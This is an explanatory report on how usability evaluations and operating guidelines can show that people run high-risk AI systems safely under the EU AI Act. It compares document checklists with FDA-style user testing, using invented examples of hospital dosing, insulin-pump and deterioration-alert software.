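# Usability Evaluations and Operating Guidelines as Evidence That People Can Safely Run High-Risk AI Systems

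## What safe use means and what the law asks providers to show

Usability evaluations and operating guidelines are two kinds of evidence that people can run an AI system safely. A usability evaluation is a study of whether the intended users can reach their goals with a system safely and effectively in its real conditions of use. Operating guidelines are everything the maker gives those users to help them run the system correctly, including written instructions, training material and on-screen prompts. Safe operation matters most for high-risk AI systems, whose errors could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. European Union law therefore places its strictest requirements for permitted AI on these systems.

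The overview page of the European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples of high-risk AI, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates borrowers, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline describes two high-risk groups under the Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The first is AI in products covered by product safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and the second is AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, education and credit (Annex III).

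### The claim and how it differs from accuracy

A system is safe to use if specified kinds of users can run it in specified conditions without unacceptable harm. If any part of that claim changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. Results from experienced radiologists in a quiet reading room may not hold for junior doctors on a night shift, even with identical software. Similarly, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends steps to make devices "safe and effective for the intended users, uses and use environments".

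Under the AI Act, providers set most of the terms of their own claim that a system is safe to use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act's definition of a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. A narrow purpose is easier to defend than a broad one. However, promotional and sales materials count towards the intended purpose, so a provider cannot sell a tool for one use and document it for another. Providers must also deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

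Evidence that a model is accurate does not show that people can use it safely. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a company can often measure that on stored data with no user present. But what happens to patients or loan applicants also depends on what people do with the output. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The user accepts a wrong output with probability *a*, and turns a right output into a wrong decision with probability *o*. If users who reject a wrong output always decide correctly, the share of wrong final decisions is *ea* + (1 − *e*)*o*.

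A more accurate system can lead to more wrong decisions, as some invented figures show. Suppose one system errs in 5% of cases, and its users accept 80% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs. About 5% of final decisions are then wrong. A second system errs twice as often, but its display makes mistakes easier to spot, so its users accept only 30% of the errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, 3.9% of final decisions are wrong. The second system is better if all mistakes are equally serious. Often they are not, and the Act accordingly defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm.

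### Who runs the system, and what can go wrong

When a hospital uses software that recommends drug doses, the company that develops the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A nurse who enters a patient's details and acts on the recommendation is a user. A pharmacist whom the hospital has assigned to monitor the system, and to disregard, override or stop it when needed, is both a user and an overseer. An organisation can also be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring system for its own use.

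If the nurse types a weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms, the software recommends about twice the right dose. This is a use error, meaning an action or failure to act whose result the provider did not intend and the user did not expect. The term does not imply that the user is to blame, and a badly labelled field may well be the cause. Automation bias, which means accepting a system's output without enough checking, is harder to see because the user does not press a wrong button. For example, after hundreds of sound recommendations, the pharmacist stops comparing them with the patient's chart and approves the wrong dose.

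The company can print the unit next to the field and make the software reject implausible weights, but a wrong weight that is plausible will still get through. The risk that remains after all such measures is called the residual risk. A provider who says that a system is safe to use is claiming that its residual risk is acceptable.

### When the duties start

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but in July 2026 EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems on the Annex III list must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to late technical standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities.

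A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore still be buying, well into the 2030s, an AI product whose provider has never had to produce the evidence the Act requires, though other product law may well require some.

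The amending Regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, the cases in which providers of AI in regulated products may skip some duties because the law on those products already protects people equally well. It leaves the wording of the duties in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged and modestly amends Article 11 for smaller companies.

### What each article requires on paper and of people

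Each of these articles can require a document, and can also require that something be true of the people who use the system. An inspector can check a document by reading it, but needs some other kind of evidence to check what is true of the users, and the Act mostly does not specify which kind.

Risk management is the framework for the other requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider has to identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns once the system is on the market, and take measures to address the risks, putting design before information and training. These measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides, so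 in practice the provider makes the first judgement.

Article 9 requires a documented process and tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand. It addresses people less directly, by requiring the provider to give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and to the likely context of use. A risk that is acceptable with hospital pharmacists may not be acceptable with temporary staff, so the provider has to know which group will use the system. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it probably does not cover a hospital's decision to leave one pharmacist in charge of four wards.

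Whether Article 9 requires tests with users is debatable. Providers must test that the AI system will "perform consistently" for its intended purpose, which could be read as a requirement about software alone. But the tests must also ensure that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including human oversight. A provider could hardly test whether people can oversee a system without involving any people. A provider who wants to avoid the expense could argue that it is enough to inspect the interface and confirm that it has a working stop button.

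The evidence goes into a file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market, keep it up to date, and write it so as to demonstrate compliance. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Several items bear on safe use:

- a basic description of the user interface, and the instructions for use
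- an assessment of the human oversight measures that the system needs, including technical measures that help people interpret its output
- the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, and signed and dated test reports
- a detailed description of the risk management system

The list does not include a test with users, so a provider could skip one without leaving an obvious gap in the documentation. A provider who ran one would presumably file the report with the other test reports. An "assessment" of oversight measures could be a study with forty nurses or a memo by an engineer. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may provide all this information in simplified form, using a form that the Commission must create.

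Article 11 is thus wholly about documents. The European Commission's *Article 13* also mainly requires a document, the instructions for use, which must cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. But this information must be "comprehensible to deployers" as well as "concise, complete, correct and clear". Unlike completeness, comprehensibility depends on who reads the text, and the surest way to check it is to give the text to its intended readers and see what they understand. A further difficulty is that a deployer is usually an organisation, so a manual that a hospital's IT department understands perfectly might satisfy the letter of Article 13 and still confuse the nurse.

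Human oversight is where the Act comes closest to the claim of safe use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider has to deliver the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
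2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt

All five conditions are about people, but some are more demanding than others. An observer could score whether people interpret the system's output correctly. Being aware of automation bias is a much weaker condition than being free of it, because the pharmacist in the example could understand the bias and still approve the wrong dose. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override the system, but it doesn't specify how often they must do so when the system is wrong. It prescribes particular conduct only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least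 two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters sorted each requirement by its main character. Forty concerned processes, 27 addressed risks specific to AI, and 20 concerned documentation. Documentation accounted for 14 of the 16 requirements in Article 13 but none of the 12 in Article 14, where eight addressed AI risks such as automation bias and four concerned processes. The raters were all AI engineers and researchers from one institution, and they agreed least on what counted as an AI risk. Lawyers might well classify some requirements differently, but not enough to remove the contrast between the two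 articles. Article 14 is the one most concerned with people, yet it requires no document of its own. A provider has to prove compliance with it through the Article 11 file, where nothing expressly requires evidence from users.

Part of the burden then passes to the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must take measures to ensure that its staff use the system according to the instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if it has reason to think even correct use may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. The paperwork is comparatively light and consists mainly of the system's automatic logs, which the hospital must keep for at least six months.

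So the provider makes its case before the sale, about overseers whom the deployer will choose. The instructions for use are the main link between provider and deployer. If they say that overseers need a pharmacy qualification and two days of training, the hospital has to act on that. Otherwise it has only the word "necessary" to go by. The 2026 amendment also loosened a related duty. Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, but the change suggests that legislators were wary of holding companies responsible for what their employees know.

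### Why medical devices supply so much of the practice

Medical-device makers have had to consider evidence from users for longer than most, because a regulator has asked for it before sale. In 2016 the FDA drafted a list of 16 device types whose applications should almost always include human factors data (data on how people interact with the device), according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Details When Human Factors Testing Is A Must*. The agency replaced that list with a risk-based draft policy in 2022 and issued the final version on 29 May 2026, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. Its Human Factors Team presented the new policy to companies in FDA slides that July.

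The agency's basic guidance on method also dates from 2016. According to the consultancy Research Collective, a revision in August 2026 left its central framework intact. Manufacturers still identify the hazards of use, improve the interface during development, control the risks, and validate the final design. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, notes that in practice companies could not always tell which devices needed such testing, especially under the 510(k) procedure for devices similar to ones already on sale. Not all of this will carry over to other AI systems. An observer can see whether a nurse has set a pump correctly, but has much less to watch when a loan officer decides to trust a credit score.

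### Four views and three questions

The AI Act leaves room for at least four views on what evidence is enough. One is that complete documents and built-in controls suffice, and its supporters can point to Annex IV, which requires little else. Another is that the provider must observe intended users carrying out the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. A more demanding view is that the provider must also measure how accurate people and the AI system are together. The most sceptical view is that no user test can show a system is safe to run, because too much depends on the workplace and on what happens after the sale.

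These views differ on whether operating guidelines change what users do, whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour at work, and who should judge the evidence and by what standard.

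## The view that complete documents and built-in controls are enough

The least demanding of the four views is that a reviewer can judge safe use without watching anyone use the system. The reviewer works through a checklist to confirm that the oversight functions exist, the instructions are complete and staff have had training. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place such checklists at one end of a range of methods, with experiments on overseers at the other. Their sample items stay close to the wording of Article 14 and include whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI output and whether there is a stop button.

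### The case for checking documents

Safe oversight requires most of the items on a good checklist. Even the most alert overseers cannot stop a system that has no stop control, or allow for a weakness that nobody has told them about. A reviewer can find such a gap without running an experiment, and finding one is good reason to reject the system.

Timing is another reason to rely on documents. A provider that sells dosing software to 200 hospitals cannot test overseers the hospitals have not yet chosen, but it can show that any overseer will have a working override, a full manual and a training course.

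User studies are also expensive. They require people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, as Langer and colleagues point out, and a ten-person company is unlikely to employ any. For document review, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, but language models may be able to do much of the reading. Marino and colleagues had three legal experts score each of 120 excerpts of technical documentation, from 1 to 5, for the probability that it complied with a given article of the AI Act. They then gave ten models the same task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but seven excerpts.

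The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts who leaned in opposite directions, and without them the figure rises to 0.786, so clearer criteria would probably help. A more basic limitation is that a language model wrote all the excerpts about fictional systems, so even perfect agreement would have been about documents with no real system or overseers behind them.

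### How the review works, item by item

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turned the Act's requirements into 66 methods of verification. They label each one as either a control, meaning a safeguard in process, documentation or organisation, or a test, meaning an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves. Seven of the methods concern human oversight:

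1. Manual override: an operator can take control at any time.
2. Supervisory control: operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.
3. Strategic governance: the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements.
4. Informed consent: users receive clear information about the use of AI and can refuse it.
5. User preferences: the system adapts to settings that users choose.
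6. Opt-in and opt-out: users can turn AI functions on and off.
7. Audit trails: tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions.

All seven are controls. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, such as running the system under extreme loads. Thirteen of the 66 methods are tests, and no test's description mentions watching people use the system.

Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to an AI system at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. They record under "manual override" that engineers and operators can overrule the system's decisions and correct its labels during development, and under "supervisory control" that safety and security engineers verify the logged outputs before they are used in final decisions. A reviewer could confirm both facts quickly. However, the evidence on overrides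 comes from development, and people who oversee the system in working vehicles may have less time and expertise.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of 488 questions for providers of AI recruitment tools, written with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Forty of the questions cover Article 14. Providers have to describe how the stop procedure works, what happens to applications already processed when the system halts, and what information helps an overseer decide to interrupt it. They also have to name the design choices that reduce automation bias, such as showing recruiters several alternatives instead of one prediction. Developers answer with documents, evaluation results and risk analyses, aiming to show that the system satisfies every item. The paper leaves user studies of the toolkit to future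 work.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has added a way to record progress. Its non-binding guide on human oversight, meant to help companies until European standards are ready, lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare (AESIA, 2025). A companion spreadsheet covers the recommended measures. According to the manual (AESIA, 2025), the company rates how difficult each measure would be and then picks one of eight "maturity levels" for it. Level 1 means that the measure is neither documented nor implemented, level 5 that it is both, and level 8 that the company considers it unnecessary, but no level shows whether the measure works. Once the company has picked a level, the spreadsheet marks the row as diagnosed and fills in what remains to be done.

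### What a pass leaves unknown

Suppose a reviewer applies such a list to the dosing software. For the override, a page in the manual and a short demonstration would be enough, in which the reviewer rejects a recommended dose, enters another, and sees the change appear in the log. This would not show whether pharmacists reject the wrong doses and accept the right ones. Hospital logs would help only a little, since an override rate of 2% could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that pharmacists rarely check the doses. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading such rates together with reviews of individual cases, because frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight.

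The reviewer checks the instructions by comparing their table of contents with the list in Article 13. Even if nothing is missing, the nurse may be unable to find the relevant page, or may misread it. Punzi and colleagues include some questions that go beyond completeness, such as how the provider verifies that deployers interpret the output correctly. But their example is a survey after deployment, which mostly shows what recruiters believe they have understood. Complete documents may also be impossible if a provider builds its product on another company's closed model and doesn't know enough about that model to answer the questions.

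The evidence of training is a syllabus and an attendance list, perhaps with marks from a final quiz, since AESIA recommends evaluating what trainees have learned. These records can't show whether the pharmacist still compares doses with the chart six months later, at the end of a long shift. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with an AI agent, separates three meanings of "oversight": how carefully people think they checked the work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers planted. Training records are not direct evidence of any of these.

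### A stop button and a timely stop

The stop button shows the gap most clearly. Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump on a hospital ward develops a fault and starts delivering too much insulin, which will harm the patient if it continues for ten minutes. The pump has a red stop button, the manual describes it, and pressing it halts the pump within five seconds, so the pump passes the item "there is a stop button".

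The separate claim that overseers press the button in time requires the nurse to notice the fault, decide to act and reach the button, and the pump to halt, all in under ten minutes. An engineer can measure the last step on a workbench, but the others depend on the nurse and the ward. For example, if the nurse checks the pump every 15 minutes and needs two minutes to decide and reach the button, the next check must come within about eight minutes of the fault. If faults start at random moments, that happens in about 53% of cases (8/15). If the nurse also recognises the fault on only 70% of first checks, the share falls to about 37%.

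The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes an item on measuring operators' average reaction time. But an average can hide late stops. If the nurse recognises every fault, the average time to reach the button is nine and a half minutes, which is within the limit even though almost half of the stops come too late. The share of faults that overseers stopped within the limit would be more useful, and someone would have to stage some faults to measure it before the sale.

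### Certifying oversight that does not work

Checklists are efficient, but Langer and colleagues object that a reviewer who relies on one may assume that oversight works because its parts are present. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the insulin pump could pass every item about its button and still have poor oversight. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. A certificate could make this worse if the hospital relaxed its other precautions because of it, or blamed the nurse when the patient came to harm.

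Adding more items would not fully solve the problem. Langer and colleagues note that the list has no natural end, since a reviewer could also ask about the skills of each overseer or the maximum length of a shift. Some additions would be useful, such as the EDPS's maximum workload for each shift, which directly affects whether people have time to look. But each addition still describes conditions that make good oversight more likely, and the reviewer has to guess how much more likely.

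Langer and colleagues raise the lack of concrete standards as a further problem for both checklists and tests. Without such standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and if an audit accepts justifications made after the fact, a company can defend whatever it has already built as the best possible option. A bank that has one employee approve 400 credit decisions a day, for example, can say that a person reviews every case and that the workload is proportionate to the risk. AESIA's level 8 allows a similar defense, because a company can rate the measures it never took as unnecessary. A reviewer can make this harder by asking for the reasons early. Punzi and colleagues have the provider fill in a table that matches each identified risk to an oversight measure and justifies the choice. A version of that table dated before the design was final would be fairly good evidence that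 the reasoning came first, though not that it was right.

### Whether tests would do better

A defender of checklists can reply that tests are expensive and that their results often don't apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues accept much of this. Someone has to plan, run and interpret each study, and reliable conclusions often take several studies. A software update or a change of staff may call for another. A provider with three kinds of users, four kinds of workplace and two major updates a year would need 24 tests a year to cover every combination. Overseers' tasks also vary. Overseeing an autonomous vehicle may require hours of vigilance, while overseeing hiring may require training in ethical reasoning.

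A provider also cannot simply rely on published results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes the empirical research on oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little evidence on how people oversee AI in real settings.

This is a good argument against requiring a full study of every system, but it does little to support checklists. If oversight depends so heavily on the workplace, using the same manual for every workplace is weaker evidence than a test in one of them.

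The more promising reply is to combine checks of documents and controls with empirical tests. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. Buscemi and colleagues call controls and tests complementary, since controls provide accountability and tests provide empirical evidence, although they list no tests for oversight. In the study by Marino and colleagues, legal experts gave the middle score of 3 in 65 of their 360 judgements, or 18%. Testing only such cases could therefore spare most providers from testing. The share among real systems could be quite different, since the researchers deliberately varied how compliant their fictional systems were.

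A rule that required testing only when the documents were ambiguous would let the insulin pump through, because its paperwork was clear, while sending providers who write badly for testing. A better rule would depend on the item being assessed. The provider would have to run a test, however good the documents were, if a pass depends on what people do under pressure and a failure could seriously hurt someone.

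Some checklists include items that call for tests. The EDPS's checklist includes testing usability with representative operators, and planting anomalies to record how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS offers it for self-assessment, not as a formal compliance tool. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, so that the deployer can see whether doctors catch them. But the matching document among AESIA's 32 is a manual that describes the mode. A provider could build the mode, write the manual and truthfully rate the measure "documented and implemented" before anyone has counted how many errors doctors catch.

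## The view that intended users must be observed doing the critical tasks

Supporters of observation hold that a provider must watch intended users carry out the critical tasks, and that documents and built-in controls are not enough evidence of safe use. They argue mainly that designers and analysts are bad at guessing what users will do. The FDA says that its own preferred desk methods "do not include actual users or represent realistic use", and that use errors often surprise the analysts.

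The FDA describes a full method in its human factors guidance. The international standard IEC 62366-1 covers much of the same material in different terms. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the standard's "summative evaluation" is the FDA's validation test, and its "hazard-related use scenario" is broader than the FDA's critical task and includes it. The institute also notes that the FDA concentrates on specific activities and methods, and the standard on the process.

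In an invented example, a company sells software that reads the vital signs and laboratory results of patients on general hospital wards. When it estimates a high risk that a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours, it alerts the patient's nurse. It misses 20% of the patients who go on to deteriorate. The ward's patient list shows "No alert" in grey beside the name of each patient without an alert.

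### Describing users, setting and interface

The company starts by describing who will use the software, where, and through what interface. The user characteristics the FDA considers relevant include eyesight, literacy, experience with similar devices and willingness to learn a new one. The relevant features of the setting include poor lighting, noise, clutter and distraction. The company can learn about these by watching people use a similar product at work and asking them why they do what they do.

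The interface covers everything the user sees, hears or touches, and the FDA counts packaging, instructions for use and training as part of it. A test of the interface therefore also tests the operating guidelines.

The company names three groups of intended users for the alert. Ward nurses receive the alerts, doctors decide on treatment, and hospital IT staff set the level of risk that triggers an alert. Because these groups do different things with the software, the FDA would expect the company to test each of them separately. If the company leaves agency nurses who work one shift a month out of its description of users, nobody will recruit them for the test, and the result will not cover them.

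### Finding the critical tasks

The company then breaks the use of the software into small steps and asks what a user could get wrong at each one, why, and what harm could follow. The FDA illustrates this with a blood glucose meter, which a user operates in seven steps. In the first few, the user does something visible, such as inserting a test strip or pricking a finger. In the last three, the user reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. Using the deterioration alert is nearly all mental work like this, so an observer can see less of it.

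Analysts can start from each step and identify the ways it might fail, or start from a harm, such as an unnoticed cardiac arrest, and identify the errors that could lead to it. The FDA also expects them to look for errors that people have made with similar products. Complaint files and public incident databases are obvious places to start, and sales and training staff often know of other errors.

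The results go into a use-related risk analysis, a table that links each user task to its possible use errors, their harms, the risk controls and the test of those controls. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two members of the FDA's Human Factors Team, show the table with nine columns. One row for the deterioration alert could look like this, turned on its side, with every entry invented:

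| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task number | 4B |
| User task | Decide whether to carry out a due check on a patient who has no alert |
| Possible use error | Nurse takes "No alert" to mean that the patient is safe, and skips or delays the check |
| Hazardous situation | Nobody is observing a patient whose decline the software has missed |
| Potential harm | Late treatment of sepsis or respiratory failure, leading to organ damage or death |
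| Severity of harm | 5 on the company's scale of 1 to 5 |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk controls | Grey text instead of a green tick (design); a statement in the instructions for use that the software misses about 20% of deteriorating patients (information); a training slide with the same figure (information) |
| How the company tests the controls | Scenario 3, a simulated night shift; knowledge question 2, on what "No alert" means |

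The FDA uses severity alone to decide whether a task is critical, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and some errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. This is a sensible way to choose what to test. But the AI Act defines risk by probability as well as severity, so a provider that follows the FDA's method may still need other evidence of how often an error happens.

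The risk controls also differ in strength. The FDA prefers design changes, then protective measures such as alarms and interlocks, and finally information such as manuals and training, because users may not have the manual at hand and they forget their training. In one of its sample analyses, a user attaches two dialysis containers to the wrong ports. Giving the containers different connectors makes this mistake physically impossible, and the FDA's example calls for no further user test of that change. No comparable change can make it impossible to misunderstand "No alert". Two of the three controls in row 4B are information, so testing them is more important.

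The company writes the table itself, so a task that it wrongly considers harmless might never be tested. The FDA's method only partly addresses this problem. Fiala and Maiorana expect the table to cover every user task, critical or not, and to grow as the company discovers new hazards. The validation test must also be able to detect errors that nobody predicted. Neither measure helps much if the company never thought of the situation in which the error occurs.

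### Testing while the design can still change

During development, the company runs formative evaluations, which are user tests meant to find problems so that the company can fix them. They can be small and informal. In a cognitive walk-through, a team member guides participants through the system and asks them to explain their thinking as they go. In a simulated-use test, participants work more independently, perhaps with a rough prototype. The FDA allows the company's own employees to take part at this stage, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it.

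Suppose the first version of the patient list showed a green tick beside patients without an alert. In a walk-through with six nurses, two thought the tick meant that a doctor had reviewed the patient. The company replaced the tick with the grey words "No alert". This solved the problem found in the walk-through, but the company didn't test how nurses understood the new words.

The FDA wants providers to keep changing and evaluating the design until it is ready. A provider that skips this process takes a commercial risk as well as a safety risk. If the final test reveals a design flaw, that test in effect becomes a formative evaluation, and the provider has to fix the flaw and test again. The Johner Institute considers the FDA's explicit demand for formative evaluation stricter than IEC 62366-1.

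### Validating the final design

The validation test is meant to show that intended users can use the finished product without serious use errors. The FDA sets four basic conditions: participants represent the actual users, they perform all the critical tasks, the interface is the final design, and the test conditions are realistic enough to represent actual use. The company must define success for each task beforehand.

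Much of the detail is about not helping the participants. Thinking aloud, which is useful in a walk-through, is unacceptable here because people don't normally narrate their work. The instructions for use should be available if they would be in practice, but nobody may tell participants to read them. If real users could phone a help line, participants can too, but the person who answers shouldn't be in the room or guide them through the tasks.

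A usability test is valid only if the participants' training matches what real users would get. If most users would get no training, the participants should get none either. Because people forget, some time should pass between training and the test. An hour is sometimes enough, but in other cases the FDA suggests a day or more.

The company's employees may not take part in the test, with rare exceptions. The FDA also expects participants to live in the United States, since clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a test with nurses in Ohio is weaker evidence for a hospital in Poland than for one in the United States.

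Observers record use errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion, and close calls, in which a user has difficulty or makes an error but recovers before it does harm. For critical tasks that consist of understanding something, the FDA recommends asking participants open, neutrally worded questions about what they know. Participants then explain what happened in an interview. The interview can't replace observation, because people may make several errors without noticing any of them.

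In the invented test, 15 ward nurses take the 20-minute online course that customers would get, then return the next day to work through part of a simulated night shift with six patients and interruptions from phone calls. The software correctly flags one patient but misses another, in bed 4, whose breathing rate has been rising. A routine check on bed 4 is due during the session, and to succeed at task 4B, the nurse has to carry it out and call a doctor.

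Thirteen of the 15 nurses carry out the check, but three of the 15 take "No alert" to mean "patient safe". Two of those three skip the check. The third does it because the ward's routine requires it, and reveals the misunderstanding only when an interviewer asks what "No alert" means. Observers alone would have recorded that nurse as a success, although the same belief could lead to a missed check on a busier night. Another nurse walks past bed 4, notices the patient's breathing on the monitor and turns back, which counts as a close call.

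### Tracing errors to their causes

The company has to work out which part of the interface contributed to each error, close call and difficulty that could lead to harm, and how. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants testing an infusion pump start to flush the tubing while it is still connected to the patient. In the interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The company redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error.

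The interviews are just as useful for the deterioration alert. The nurse with the close call had understood the words but was distracted by a phone call. The two who skipped the check say they took "No alert" as a test result, like a negative blood test, and nothing on the patient list suggested otherwise. The 20% figure was on page 14 of the instructions, which none of the 15 nurses opened, and on one training slide, which the three did not remember. The cause is therefore the wording and where the company put the warning. The company needs new test data to show that any change it makes works.

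Some errors come from the test itself. The FDA gives the example of a participant who doesn't check an expiry date because nobody expects expired parts in a test. A company may label such an error a "test artifact" and take no action. This is reasonable in moderation, but the company could also use the label to explain away bad results, for example by saying that nurses skipped a check only because the patient was a mannequin. To guard against this, the FDA says that many such explanations may mean the test was unrealistic and needs repeating.

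For AI systems, the cause may also lie outside the interface. In another of the FDA's sample analyses, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has repeatedly given false alarms. The FDA's first listed remedy is to reduce the number of false alarms, which for an AI system means changing the model or the alert threshold.

### Judging the remaining risk

No device is free of risk, and the FDA doesn't expect validation tests to be free of errors. But if serious errors persist, the company must show that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version.

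The FDA's example of an acceptable residual risk is a blood glucose meter whose users are supposed to disinfect the skin before pricking a finger. Several participants read the warning, understood the risk of infection and skipped the step anyway, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA concludes that further changes to the interface would probably not help, and that the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

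This reasoning is harder to accept for AI oversight. Suppose some nurses know the software misses one patient in five but still skip checks when there is no alert. The company could call this a habit that no interface can change. But the software may have created the habit, since nurses with no alerts to wait for would have had more reason to check. A reader should ask whether the company tried any other design, such as a list showing when each patient is next due for a check, before it blamed habit.

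### What the report must contain

The method produces a human factors report, which the FDA wants in full only for submissions in the highest of its three categories. The outline used to be in an appendix to the method guidance. According to Research Collective, it has in effect moved to the guidance on submissions that the agency issued in May 2026. Fiala and Maiorana list eight parts:

| Part | Main contents | Why a reader needs it |
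|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusion and summary | The claim that intended users can use the device without serious use errors, and any remaining risk | It states the exact claim that the other parts have to support |
| 2. Users, uses, settings and training | Each user group, the conditions of use and the planned training | A hospital can check whether its own staff and wards are similar |
| 3. User interface | Pictures, the sequence of operation and the labelling | It identifies what the company tested, so that later changes are visible |
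| 4. Known use problems | Errors with earlier models and similar devices | It shows which errors the company already had reason to expect |
| 5. Preliminary analyses and evaluations | Formative tests, their findings and the resulting changes | It shows whether the final test was the company's first serious look at users |
| 6. Hazards and risks of use | Possible errors, harms, severity and risk controls | It connects each harm to a control and to the evidence for that control |
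| 7. Critical tasks | The list of critical tasks and how the company chose them | A clinician can spot a dangerous task that is missing |
| 8. Validation test | Participants, training, tasks, success criteria, errors, interviews and causes | It lets a reader disagree with the company's explanation of an error |

Reviewers can use parts 6 to 8 to follow a single risk through the whole process. They might start with the harm in row 4B, find scenario 3 in the test protocol, and read what the two nurses who skipped the check said afterwards. If any step is missing, they know what to ask for. The FDA's original outline had companies attach the full protocol and samples of the scripts and forms, but not all the raw data.

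### A report for safety and a report for measurement

Outside medicine, the usual model for a usability report is the common industry format from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC. Its first international version, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2006), is for formal tests that collect quantitative measurements, and particularly suits tests of finished products and comparisons between products. It is meant to help organisations decide whether to release or buy software. According to an extract in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the format is not structured for tests that aim to identify problems.

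For the invented test, a report in the 2006 format could state that 13 of 15 nurses (87%) completed task 4B, and add their average time and satisfaction scores. The nurse who misunderstood "No alert" but did the check would count as a success. The FDA report would focus on the three misunderstandings, the harm that could follow and the wording that caused them. It treats time as a measure of success only where speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. But a hospital choosing between two alert systems could compare 87% with another product's figure much more easily than it could compare two lists of problems.

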